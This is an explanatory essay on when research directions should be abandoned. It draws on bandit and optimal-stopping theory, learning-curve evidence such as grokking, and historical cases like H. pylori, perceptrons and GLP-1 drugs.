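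The total work done before stopping depends only on λ and on the beliefs at the start and the end, not on how many people or programs share it. Four agents that pool their results therefore reach any given belief in a quarter of the time. But they should keep working until their belief is lower than the point where one agent would stop, because a breakthrough by any of them benefits all four. At a discount rate of 1% a week, they should stop at a belief of about 0.3%, after 59 weeks of combined work, which takes them about 15 weeks. A single agent should stop after 46 weeks.

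### The Gittins index

The statistician John Gittins found that, under certain conditions, a searcher with more than two options can score each one using only what is known about that option. The searcher works on the option with the highest score, updates that score based on the result, and repeats. Under these conditions, no other policy does better on average.

The number is called the Gittins index. It is the guaranteed steady income at which the searcher would be indifferent between taking the income at once and trying the option first, knowing the income will still be available at any time. The index is higher than the option's expected payoff whenever there is something useful left to learn, because the searcher can try the option and keep it only if it turns out well.

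In the model of Cripps and colleagues, rearranging the formula for p* gives the index of the risky option as (1 + μ)gp/(μ + p). A direction that has a 10% chance of being good, and would yield 10 a week if it were, has an expected payoff of 1 a week. At a discount rate of 1% a week its index is 5.5, so the searcher should try it before a direction that is certain to yield 5. At a discount rate of 10% the index drops to 1.8. A search that ranks directions by average score ignores this difference. AIRA's bonus for neglected branches is a rough substitute, though it isn't derived from the value of the information those branches might provide.

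The Gittins index requires that the searcher works on one option at a time, that an option doesn't change while the searcher ignores it, and that results from one option carry no information about another. The last condition is hard to meet in research, where two directions often depend on the same dataset, code or assumption.

### Settling on the worse option for ever

An optimal searcher can end up with the wrong option permanently. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a shop that can charge one of a few prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. The shop learns about a price only by charging it. Rothschild proved that the shop may never find out which price is best, even if it sets prices optimally and has unlimited time.

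Suppose the better price has an unlucky run early on. Charging it again would cost the shop some expected profit today, while the benefit of discovering the error would come later and so be discounted. Once the expected benefit falls below the cost, the shop switches to the other price. It then gets no more data on the better one, so it has no reason to switch back. Cripps and colleagues find the same behaviour in their model, where such mistakes become rarer as the searcher becomes more patient and as the possible reward grows.

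Economists call this incomplete learning. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended the result to a general class of bandit problems in which the Gittins index gives the best policy. Discounting causes incomplete learning because it makes the total loss from a lasting error finite, even in an endless game, so that loss can be smaller than the reward given up to discover the error.

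An automated search with a fixed budget is much like the discounting shop. Information that arrives near the end can improve few remaining decisions, so it makes sense to explore early and stop revisiting old directions later. It becomes a mistake to rely on the final ranking when someone treats it as knowledge about the directions and carries it into the next project, because a new budget removes the old reasons for not checking.

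### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) coined the term "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* for the bias that arises when bad first results stop the sampling that would have corrected them. The term refers to a cat that has sat on a hot stove and won't sit on a cold one either. Their argument covers all kinds of learners, including organisations and processes of competitive selection, and they find that the bias works especially against risky and unfamiliar options.

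Sampling an option less after poor early results can bias a learner's estimate of it, even if the learner doesn't stop sampling altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. The learner's final estimate, the average of all its samples, has an expected value of −0.141 rather than zero, and it is negative in more than 58% of cases.

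This happens because extra samples dilute the first impression. If the first two results average +1, ten more will pull the overall average down to about 0.17. If they average −1, a single further result pulls it up only to about −0.67. Early bad luck therefore affects the final average more than early good luck does. By the same arithmetic, a learner who stops sampling after a poor start ends up with an average of −0.235.

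The bias is proportional to the noise. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, Denrell's learner ends up at −0.705. So if two directions are equally good on average but one is more erratic, a search that follows early results will tend to rate the erratic one lower. This is a problem in research because a team that cares mostly about its best result should often prefer the erratic direction.

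Better statistics only partly solve the problem. A Bayesian learner who starts with a reasonable range of expectations and weighs each result correctly makes no error on average. But Denrell proves that, with normal distributions, most such learners will still underestimate an option if they sample it more after good results. Their errors average to zero because the minority who overestimate it are further from the truth. If a hundred teams each tried the same research direction and responded rationally to their early results, most would underestimate it, and a survey of their opinions would look like a consensus.

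It is less clear how much the effect matters in human behaviour. Denrell cites supporting evidence from experiments on risk-taking and field data on executives. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* notes that earlier experiments reached mixed conclusions and that some found the effect weak. People may forget, get bored or retry things for no good reason, and Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias. A program with a perfect log and a strict selection rule lacks these accidental protections, so it may be more prone to the bias than people are.

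The drawback of deliberate protection, as Denrell and March point out, is that a learner who is slower to reject options will also spend longer on those that are poor in both the short and the long run.

### When the alternative is to look for something else

In the calculations so far, the searcher who stops either saves a weekly cost or moves to an option that is already available. A researcher who drops a project often has to find a new one first. McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018) study this case in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*. Staying with a project delays whatever the researcher would have found next, so the value of the alternative depends on the researcher's own stopping rule.

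They find that the researcher should stay longer with a project if projects are more likely to succeed, and leave sooner if new projects turn up faster or successful ones finish faster. The researcher should also stay longer if bad projects tend to fail visibly, because the absence of a failure is then some evidence that the project is good, which makes the lack of success so far less discouraging.

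The chance of success hardly affects when to stop, as long as it is fairly low. INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, a plain-language account of the work, puts the limit at about 50%, and most creative work falls below that. The researcher mainly needs to know how fast new projects arrive and how fast successful ones finish.

A simplified version with no discounting shows why. Let a be the average time it takes to find a new project, p the chance that a project is good, λ the rate at which good projects succeed, and T the time after which the researcher gives up. The researcher wants to reach a success as soon as possible. The expected wait is

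(a + (1 − p)T) / (p(1 − e^(−λT))) + 1/λ

and the T that makes it shortest satisfies

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λa / (1 − p)

The chance of success, p, appears only in the factor 1/(1 − p), which is close to 1 when p is small and only 2 when p is 50%. A low chance of success makes the current project less attractive, but it makes every replacement less attractive too, and the two effects nearly cancel. If it takes four weeks to find a project and a good one takes ten weeks on average, the researcher should give up after 7.8 weeks when 1% of projects are good, 8.2 weeks when 10% are, and 10.5 weeks when 50% are. The stopping time changes much only when the chance of success is high, reaching 19 weeks at 90%.

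With a 10% chance of success, the best time to give up is after 8.2 weeks, and a researcher who does so drops 44% of good projects. If finding a new project took three days instead of four weeks, the best time to give up would fall to 2.9 weeks, and the researcher would drop about 75% of good projects. Nearly all of those decisions would be sensible, because the researcher would find another good project soon enough.

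This argument assumes an endless supply of new projects, each as promising as the last and independent of it. A language model can produce a new idea in seconds, which seems to favour very quick pruning in automated research, but a model that keeps proposing small variations on the same few ideas doesn't meet that assumption. Quick pruning would then mean abandoning good directions for near-copies of ones that had already failed. Time spent building tools or learning how to test a direction also counts towards *a*, and it can easily exceed the time spent thinking of the idea.

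McCardle and colleagues find that a higher discount rate makes the researcher stay with a project longer, whereas in the model of Cripps and colleagues it makes the searcher quit sooner, because the safe option yields rewards immediately. In McCardle's model, a researcher who leaves must first search for a new project and cannot succeed during that time, while the current project might succeed tomorrow. An impatient researcher gives more weight to that near-term chance. In the example with a 10% chance of success, a discount rate of 5% a week raises the best time to give up from 8.2 to 8.6 weeks, and a rate of 20% raises it to 10.2.

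*Dead ends* (Sadler, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for a person who loses time whenever they need a new idea. Larger rewards and greater impatience both make that person spend longer on each idea and accept worse ideas. Sadler offers this to explain evidence that people are sometimes more innovative when their incentives are weaker.

If coming up with a new idea takes a fixed amount of effort instead of time, time pressure can make a person either quit an idea sooner or stay with it longer. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, finds that a very patient person stays with each idea for a long time, since a faster success isn't worth the effort of thinking of another. Some time pressure makes that person move on sooner, but a lot of it makes them stay longer again to put off that effort. So we can't tell whether a deadline will cause premature abandonment without knowing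 what a researcher has to do after quitting.

### Unknown difficulty

Wu's main result concerns an unsolved problem. An approach may have failed so far because it is flawed, or because the problem is hard and even a valid approach takes a long time. In Wu's model, each approach is valid or flawed independently of the others, and a valid approach succeeds at a higher rate if the problem is easy.

If the searcher knows the difficulty, the Gittins index applies, and the best policy is to work on each approach for a fixed amount of time, drop it, think of a new one and never go back. If the difficulty is unknown, that policy is no longer the best, because a failure on one approach changes what the searcher should believe about all the others.

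For example, suppose a valid approach takes five weeks on average to succeed if the problem is easy and 50 if it is hard. The searcher thinks easy and hard are equally likely, and each approach has a 50% chance of being valid. After ten weeks without success on approach A, the chance that A is valid has fallen to 32%. The searcher then spends ten weeks on each of four other approaches, also without success. The chance that the problem is hard is now 91%. Ten weeks without success on a hard problem is only weak evidence against an approach, so the chance that A is valid has risen back to 42%, even though nobody has done any more work on it.

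That alone doesn't make A the best choice, because progress is also slower on a hard problem. But A's disadvantage relative to a new approach shrinks. Straight after A failed, a new approach was about three times as likely as A to succeed in the following week. After four more failures, it is only about 1.7 times as likely. Since coming up with a new approach also takes work, at some point returning to the old ones becomes the better choice.

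Wu proves that the best policy alternates between new and old approaches. The searcher works on approach A up to some limit, then thinks of approach B and works on it until B has received as much effort as A. The searcher then splits time equally between A and B up to a higher limit before thinking of approach C. The limit rises with each new approach. This policy requires a record of which approaches have been tried and how much effort each received, so a keep-or-revert loop that stores only the current best code can't follow it.

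The policy can also look irrationally persistent from outside. If hard problems are slow to solve but not impossible, Wu's searcher never stops coming up with new approaches, even on a problem that would not have been worth starting if known to be hard. After enough work on the existing approaches, the searcher becomes nearly sure that they are all flawed. Flawed approaches fail on easy and hard problems alike, so their failure is no longer evidence of difficulty, and the searcher's estimate of the difficulty returns to its starting value. If hard problems are impossible, the searcher eventually stops looking for new approaches and spreads its remaining effort over those it already has.

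## Does a plateau show that a direction is exhausted?

A plateau proves that a direction is exhausted only if its returns diminish, meaning that each unit of work adds no more than the one before. The models so far did not account for work improving a direction. When it does, whether it is safe to drop a direction that has stopped improving depends on how its progress can change with further work.

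### Improving bandits

In an improving bandit problem, an arm's reward can grow as the gambler pulls it more often. Each of the k arms has its own reward function f, where f(t) is the reward from the arm's t-th pull. The function never decreases, and it depends only on how many times the gambler has pulled that arm, so the arm's reward doesn't change while the gambler pulls others. Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, list choosing a research area among the decisions the problem describes.

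If rewards can rise in any pattern, no strategy does well. Blum and Ravichandran give the example of an arm that pays 0 until it has had half of the available pulls and 1 on every pull after that, while the other arms always pay 0. The gambler can't identify the good arm without giving it more than half of the pulls, and only one arm can get that many. If there are 20 arms and the good one is in a random position, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of earning anything.

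Theorists therefore usually assume diminishing returns:

f(t+1) − f(t) ≤ f(t) − f(t−1)

Under this assumption a plateau is conclusive, because if one pull adds nothing, no later pull can add anything. More generally, an arm's final reward can't exceed its current reward plus its latest gain times the number of pulls left. Suppose a direction scores 40 with 90 attempts left, and a rival already scores 60. If the last attempt added 0.1 points, the direction can't get past 49, so dropping it is safe. If the last attempt added 0.5 points, the direction could still reach 85. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison in an algorithm that commits to an arm once its current reward exceeds the highest reward any rival could still reach.

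Noise undermines this reasoning. If a score of 40 can be off by 5%, readings will range from 38 to 42 and hide a real gain of 0.5 points. In *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits*, Li (2026) gives examples in which rules based on the latest gain do arbitrarily badly once scores contain such errors.

### What diminishing returns can guarantee

Even with exact scores, the gambler may discover a plateau too late for switching to help. Suppose the rewards from two arms rise by 0.01 per pull, but one arm's reward stops rising after 50 pulls, and the gambler has 100 pulls in total. A gambler who starts with that arm discovers the plateau at pull 51. Staying with it earns 37.8 in total, while switching earns only 25.5 because the other arm's reward has to rise from the bottom, so the gambler should stay even though the first arm is exhausted. Starting with the other arm would have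 earned 50.5.

Since some loss is unavoidable, theorists compare strategies by their competitive ratio, which is the best arm's total reward divided by the strategy's total reward in the worst case. In *Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward*, Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2022) find that the best ratio achievable without random choices is of order k, the number of arms. In the hard case, all the arms climb at the same rate, and all but one flatten after a fraction 1/k of the horizon. No rule can give every arm more than that fraction of the pulls, so at least one arm is never pulled past the point where the others flatten, and it may be the good one. With 20 arms, the rule then earns at most 0.05 per pull, while pulling the good arm every time would raise its reward to 1 and earn an average of 0.5.

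Patil and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this order if the horizon is long enough. It estimates what each arm would have earned if it had been pulled as often as the most-pulled arm and had kept improving at its latest rate, then pulls the arm with the highest estimate. It leaves an arm for good only if the arm has stopped improving, which protects what they call "late bloomers". Dividing the pulls equally among the arms also gives late bloomers a chance, but its ratio is much worse, of order k².

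Choosing arms at random improves the ratio to order √k, because no one can then place the good arm where the rule is sure to neglect it. Blum and Ravichandran prove that no strategy can achieve a better order. In their hard case, the bad arms flatten after a fraction 1/√k of the horizon. With 100 arms, that is a tenth of the horizon. At most ten arms can be tried for that long, so the good arm is among them at most 10% of the time.

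Li's rule for reaching this order is to pick √k arms at random, divide half of the pulls equally among them, and use the other half on whichever arm then gives the highest reward. With 100 directions, the searcher would try ten and ignore 90, because in the worst case it is better to do a reasonable amount of work on a few directions than a little on all of them. The guarantee is weak in absolute terms, since with 100 arms it is only about a seventieth of the reward the best arm would give. Blum and Ravichandran show that their own results also hold when the goal is the highest single reward instead of the total, which is closer to what most research teams want.

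### A rising threshold

Blum and Ravichandran's algorithm picks an arm at random and keeps it while its reward stays above a line that rises steadily over the horizon. Blum, Garicano and colleagues allow the line to curve. Their algorithm keeps pulling an arm while

f(t) ≥ m(t/τ)^α

where m is an estimate of the best arm's final reward, τ is roughly the length of the horizon, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how early the rule demands good results. When an arm falls below the threshold, the algorithm abandons it and moves to a random arm that it hasn't tried.

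Unlike a patience rule, this rule depends on how high an arm's reward is, not on whether it has risen lately. If m = 1 and τ = 100, then with α = 1 the threshold rises by 0.01 per pull, and the rule drops an arm stuck at 0.2 on pull 21. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.1 at the first pull and 0.2 at the fourth, so the rule drops the same arm on pull 5. It would drop an arm stuck at 0.8 on pull 81 with α = 1 and on pull 65 with α = 0.5.

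The lower α wastes less work on bad arms, but it also drops some good ones. An arm whose reward rises steadily as f(t) = t/100 would reach 1 by the end, but with α = 0.5 the rule drops it immediately because its first reward, 0.01, is below the threshold of 0.1.

| Arm | Reward at pull 100 | Dropped if α = 1 | Dropped if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at 0.2 | 0.2 | Pull 21 | Pull 5 |
| Fast start, √(t/100) | 1 | Never | Never |
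| Steady climb, t/100 | 1 | Never | Pull 1 |
| Slow start, (t/100)² | 1 | Pull 1 | Pull 1 |

The slow starter gains more from each pull than from the one before. This violates the assumption of diminishing returns, so neither setting protects it.

Blum and colleagues give conditions under which the rule never drops the best arm. First, for some exponent β, every arm's reward after t pulls, f(t), must be at least f(T)(t/T)^β, where T is the total number of pulls. A small β means that arms get much of their final reward early, and every arm with diminishing returns that starts at 0 or above satisfies the condition with β = 1. Second, α must be greater than β, and m must be at most f\*(T)(τ/T)^α, where f\* is the best arm's reward function. The competitive ratio is then of order k^(α/(1+α)). For 1,000 arms, that is about 32 with α = 1 and 10 with α = 0.5, ignoring constant factors.

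Setting m too high can be as harmful as setting α too low. If the searcher expects the best arm to reach 2 when it will only reach 1, the threshold with α = 1 rises by 0.02 per pull, and the rule immediately drops the steady climber, which is the best arm.

Someone starting on a new problem won't know the right α, so Blum and colleagues suggest learning it from similar past problems. They tested different values on real learning curves from 27 datasets, treating 22 machine-learning methods as the arms. On most datasets the choice of α made little difference compared with random variation. It mattered on a minority, and low values seemed to work best where good and bad methods separated early. Li proves that with exact scores a search can do nearly as well without knowing m, β or the horizon. With noisy scores, a search that knows neither m nor β does worse by an extra factor that grows slowly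 with the number of arms, and knowing either one avoids this.

### Do real curves have diminishing returns?

Few research directions produce a neat curve of progress against effort. The closest large body of evidence is learning curves, which track how a machine-learning method performs as it is trained on more data. For *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) collected these curves for standard methods on 72 datasets. They treated a curve as well-behaved unless a statistical test showed otherwise. Still, 14.3% of the curves either got worse with more data at some point or broke diminishing returns, and 10.3% of all curves broke diminishing returns. The test's false alarm rate could be as high as 5%, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

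The odd curves were concentrated in a few methods. They made up 1.5% of the curves for decision trees, 28% for a basic kind of neural network and 58% for one type of support vector machine, an older classification method. Some of the neural networks improved abruptly. Rescaling the input data to a standard range largely fixed the neural networks' curves but did little for most other methods, so an odd curve can come from a careless setup or from the method itself.

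A plateau can also mislead a search that compares directions, even if they all have diminishing returns. In the example above, the arm stuck at 0.2 is ahead of the steady climber until pull 20, when their curves cross. A search that dropped the lower arm at pull 10 would lose the steady climber. Yan and colleagues ran successive halving on two groups of five methods. It almost always chose the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but it did so less often and ended up with larger errors in the group whose curves often crossed.

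These curves show how one fixed method performs as it gets more data. Progress in a research direction is probably less regular, because a new tool or a corrected bug can improve every later result.

### Delayed generalisation

The best-known example of a plateau that ended is "grokking", which Power, Burda and colleagues discovered at OpenAI (*Grokking*, 2022). They trained a small neural network on half of the entries in a table of division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96, and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. Its score on the test entries barely improved for 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. A rule that ended runs after 50,000 steps without clear improvement in the test score would have stopped this one while the network still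 appeared able only to memorise.

Power and colleagues chose conditions that made the delay extreme. They left out weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's internal numbers small and that considerably improved generalisation in their other experiments. With more training data, training and test scores rose more or less together. When the network learned from only about 25% to 30% of a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing another 1% lengthened the wait by 40% to 50%.

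In *Omnigrok*, published later in 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it had first appeared. They traced the delay to a mismatch between how the training error and the test error depend on the size of the network's weights. So a long plateau can result from the training setup, and changing the setup may work better than waiting. Researchers are now looking for similar delays in ordinary language-model training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that compares grammar examples containing phrases the model has been trained on with examples containing phrases it hasn't.

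It is still hard to tell a plateau that will end from one that won't. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) notes that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so, and the usual scores look the same in both cases. It reports that one measure of curvature, or how sharply the error changes as the network's internal numbers change, grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before the network generalised, starting 600 to 1,600 steps in advance. This warning is useful, but in a plateau of 100,000 steps, most patience rules would have ended the run long before it appeared.

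Sometimes a score plateaus even though the model is improving. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a metric with a threshold can make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to about 3%, which looks almost flat on a graph. If the accuracy per step then rises to 90% and later 99%, the success rate rises to 35% and then 90%. Measuring the accuracy per step would have shown the search's progress throughout.

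### Three flat curves with different causes

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train a four-billion-parameter language model on a family of programming puzzles. Before training, the model couldn't solve the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers tried three ways of rewarding it, and with all three, the share of fully solved puzzles stayed below 1% for hundreds of training steps.

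The first method rewarded only complete solutions. The model never produced one, so it had nothing to learn from and stopped improving. Longer training alone would probably not have helped. The second method gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The partial-credit score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, while the share of full solutions stayed below 0.01%. In the third method, the researchers started with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only full solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then it found the key strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

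A pruning rule based only on full solutions could easily have treated these three runs alike. But the model made 768 attempts at every training step, so even a 0.5% success rate, which looks much like zero on a graph, would have given it about four correct solutions per step to learn from, while a rate of zero would have given it none.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such jumps when a model trains on problems of mixed length. Its theorem, which depends on simplifying assumptions, predicts that reward on the longer problems stays near zero for a long period and then rises rapidly. During that period, the model's score on the shorter problems is already near its maximum, but training on them continues to improve the model's internal features.

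### Deceptive objectives

In the partial-credit run, the model improved on the score it was given but got almost no closer to a full solution, so more time with the same score would have been wasted. This is a different danger from stopping too early. A score is deceptive if improving it leads a search away from the goal or into a dead end.

The standard example is a maze in which a robot starts ten metres from the exit, with a wall in between, and the only way round the wall first takes it 25 metres away. A search that rewards closeness to the exit will send the robot to the wall and keep it there, at a local optimum, however long the search runs, because the correct route lowers the robot's score at first.

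The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search as a remedy. It ignores the objective and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already tried. In a maze, it would reward the robot for reaching new places, including places further from the exit, and so might find the way round. In their experiments with simulated robots in deceptive mazes, novelty search did better than searching for the objective directly.

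However, novelty search requires someone to define what counts as different. Position is a natural measure in a maze, and the number of positions is limited. Research has no equally obvious measure, and a search could keep producing new but useless ideas forever. Novelty search is therefore better evidence against relying on a single score than for ignoring scores altogether.

### How many flat curves stay flat?

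One objection to these examples is that people remember the plateaus that ended, while most flat curves stay flat. There is good evidence that stopping runs early often loses little accuracy, at least in tuning. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) simulated searches through 200 neural networks with different settings on each of 17 datasets. The most aggressive rule was to train every network for one epoch, a single pass through the training data, and then train only the best three for the full 100 epochs. This used about 500 epochs in total, compared with 20,000 for training every network to the end. It often lost little or no accuracy, though on some datasets the loss was statistically significant. More sophisticated rules, including successive halving, did little or no better than training every network for the same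 fixed number of epochs.

Egele and colleagues explain this by the fact that some of the best networks were already among the best after one epoch. Slow starters may still catch up, but a search that needs only one good network can discard them all if at least one fast starter is just as good. Two hundred versions of the same type of network will usually include such a fast starter, but a set of research directions may not.

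Late rises were probably a small minority of the curves collected by Yan and colleagues. A curve that stays flat and then clearly rises violates diminishing returns, so it should be among the 10.3% of curves that did, a group that also includes other shapes such as temporary peaks in the error. But designing a pruning rule requires knowing what share of the curves that were flat at a given point later rose, and neither study counted this.

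Plateaus that never end are also hard to count, because every experiment stops at some point. Power and colleagues found that the network never generalised on some arithmetic operations, but they stopped those runs after 100,000 steps, a point at which their most famous run had barely begun to improve. The stopped runs did use weight decay, which should have sped up generalisation, so many of the failures may be real, but some might have succeeded with more time.

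Even if nearly all flat research directions stay flat, dropping all of them can be a mistake, because the decision also depends on how much a late success is worth. If one flat direction in 20 would rise after ten more units of work, a rule that drops them all is right 95% of the time. But continuing them all would take 200 units of work per success, so continuing is better if a success is worth more than that.

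## Which ideas has science dropped too early, and how common is that?

Researchers usually can't know whether a dropped direction would have succeeded, but sometimes they have gone back to one and made it work. Four well-known examples are bacteria as a cause of ulcers, neural networks, drugs based on the hormone GLP-1, and messenger RNA as a medicine. Most of the people who quit had better reasons than popular accounts suggest; these accounts tend to blame each delay on one foolish decision.

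### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

In the early 20th century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused peptic ulcers (open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine), while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported on stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. For the next three decades, research and treatment focused on acid. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified *Helicobacter pylori*, which turned out to be the main cause of ulcers. They received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

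Palmer's staining method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria such as *H. pylori*. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, note that an earlier paper by Freedberg and Barron had warned about the stain, and that Palmer cited this paper. His large sample did little to protect against the error because all 1,180 results shared the same fault, like repeated runs of the same faulty code.

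Radomski and colleagues ran a digital text analysis on English-language ulcer research from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Palmer's negative result therefore can't have been the main reason they lost interest in stomach bacteria, though that is the usual explanation, which *Helicobacter pylori Infection* repeats.

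Earlier failures had done much to discredit the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. One researcher, Turck, linked ulcers to a gut bacterium, but others couldn't reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and he recommended removing them. Other laboratories couldn't replicate his results either, and by 1940 his theory had lost credibility. Both men had picked the wrong microbe, so their failures were only weak evidence against bacteria in general. Meanwhile, the surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity alone could cause ulcers, and that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion treated them effectively.

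Moving most research effort to acid was therefore defensible. The belief that healthy stomachs are sterile was harder to justify, because researchers reported bacteria in stomachs both before and after Palmer's paper. Nearly all of them dismissed the bacteria as accidental or as a consequence of the ulcer. Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, but their study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up. If the bacterial hypothesis was already out of favour in the 1940s, it was neglected for about forty years rather than thirty.

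Stomach biopsies helped to revive the idea. Doctors did not routinely take them before 1970, according to *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism*. Warren, a pathologist, noticed curved bacteria in biopsy samples in 1979, and Marshall later joined him to try to grow them.

Marshall described in his Nobel lecture how he and Warren nearly failed to grow the bacterium. The laboratory threw out culture plates after two days if nothing had grown, which was long enough for most familiar bacteria, and some thirty samples produced nothing. Over the Easter holiday of 1982, staff left a set of plates in the incubator for several extra days, and colonies of the slow-growing organism appeared.

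Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper met great scepticism, but *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* dates its wide acceptance to within a few years. Some philosophers, beginning with Kevin Zollman, have used the case to argue that scientists can share results too freely. Radomski and colleagues dispute this because they found that Palmer played a smaller role in the case than had been thought.

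### Neural networks

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. Rosenblatt had a procedure guaranteed to find suitable weights if any existed.

For some simple tasks, no suitable weights exist. Suppose a perceptron should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, so the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off. An extra layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but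 in the 1960s nobody had a good method for training such a layer.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved general limits on what perceptrons can do in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. For example, a perceptron can tell whether an odd number of its inputs are on only if at least one unit in its first layer is connected to every input. That makes the task impractical for large images. Their theorems did not cover networks with several trainable layers. For those, they offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

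Neural network research was already in trouble before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, the book popularly blamed for killing it. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran reached this conclusion in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), using interviews with many of the people involved. Minsky and Papert's arguments had been circulating for years before the book came out, and researchers knew that they couldn't train multilayer networks. Some leading groups had already moved on. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to adaptive filters for signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols. Symbolic AI also received most of the large government grants. No single person or agency decided to abandon neural networks, but the book later made it look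 as if a proof had settled the matter.

Neural network research stayed out of favour in the United States for about fifteen years, although a few researchers there and in Japan and Finland carried on. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train multilayer networks to develop useful internal features. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the final error, working backwards from the output. Paul Werbos had described the method for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it attracted little attention.

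Researchers in 1969 were right that they couldn't train the neural networks they needed, but they had no proof that it was impossible. Werbos's thesis came only five years later, so a larger field might well have adopted backpropagation a decade sooner. It is less clear what the field would have gained in that decade, because the most impressive results came after 2010 and depended on computing power and datasets that nobody had in the 1970s. Neural networks were clearly worth returning to, but that doesn't prove that more work on them in 1975 would have achieved more than the work that replaced it.

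### GLP-1 drugs

Pfizer gave up a chance to lead the market for drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite and makes the pancreas release insulin when blood sugar is high. These drugs now treat diabetes and obesity, and sales of one of them, semaglutide, passed $18 billion in 2023.

Pfizer backed a small company called MetaBio to develop GLP-1 as a diabetes treatment, but abandoned the programme around 1990. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School who took part in the early work, recounts this in *Drug Development Failure* (2024). He quotes a senior Pfizer leader's view that there would never be another injectable diabetes therapy besides insulin. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led the development of GLP-1 drugs at the Danish company Novo Nordisk, singles out that remark in an interview with *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* (2024).

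Other people had the same doubt. In IMS Magazine's *Where the Data Leads* (2026), the GLP-1 researcher Daniel Drucker recalls the prevailing attitude: "Why would we want to stimulate insulin secretion through another injection?" Eli Lilly declined to pursue a patent on GLP-1 for obesity, and ConscienHealth (2025) attributes that decision to a belief that obesity was benign.

Natural GLP-1 also posed a serious technical problem because its half-life in the blood is one to two minutes. Studies in 1992 and 1993 confirmed that it lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes, but patients had to receive it by continuous infusion. *Joel Habener, Svetlana Mojsov, and Lotte Bjerre Knudsen awarded Lasker prize* notes that later tests with injections under the skin were disappointing because an enzyme quickly broke the hormone down.

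Novo Nordisk didn't do much better at first. It tried the natural hormone, which caused skin reactions, and then small-molecule drugs, which didn't work. Knudsen says a year spent making the molecule more stable raised its half-life from two minutes to five. By the mid-1990s the company had little to show and assigned her to make a last attempt. Her team attached a fatty acid to the hormone so that it would bind to albumin, a common blood protein that protects it from the enzyme and the kidneys. One of the roughly 200 compounds they made, liraglutide, entered clinical development in 1997. Novo Nordisk had to repeat one phase of testing because the first dose was too low, and the drug won its first approval in 2009.

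A second solution was a peptide that researchers found in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, in the early 1990s. It activates the same receptor as GLP-1 but resists the enzyme, and its half-life is about two to four hours, according to *For Weight Loss*. Amylin Pharmaceuticals developed a synthetic version, exenatide, which in 2005 became the first approved drug of this class.

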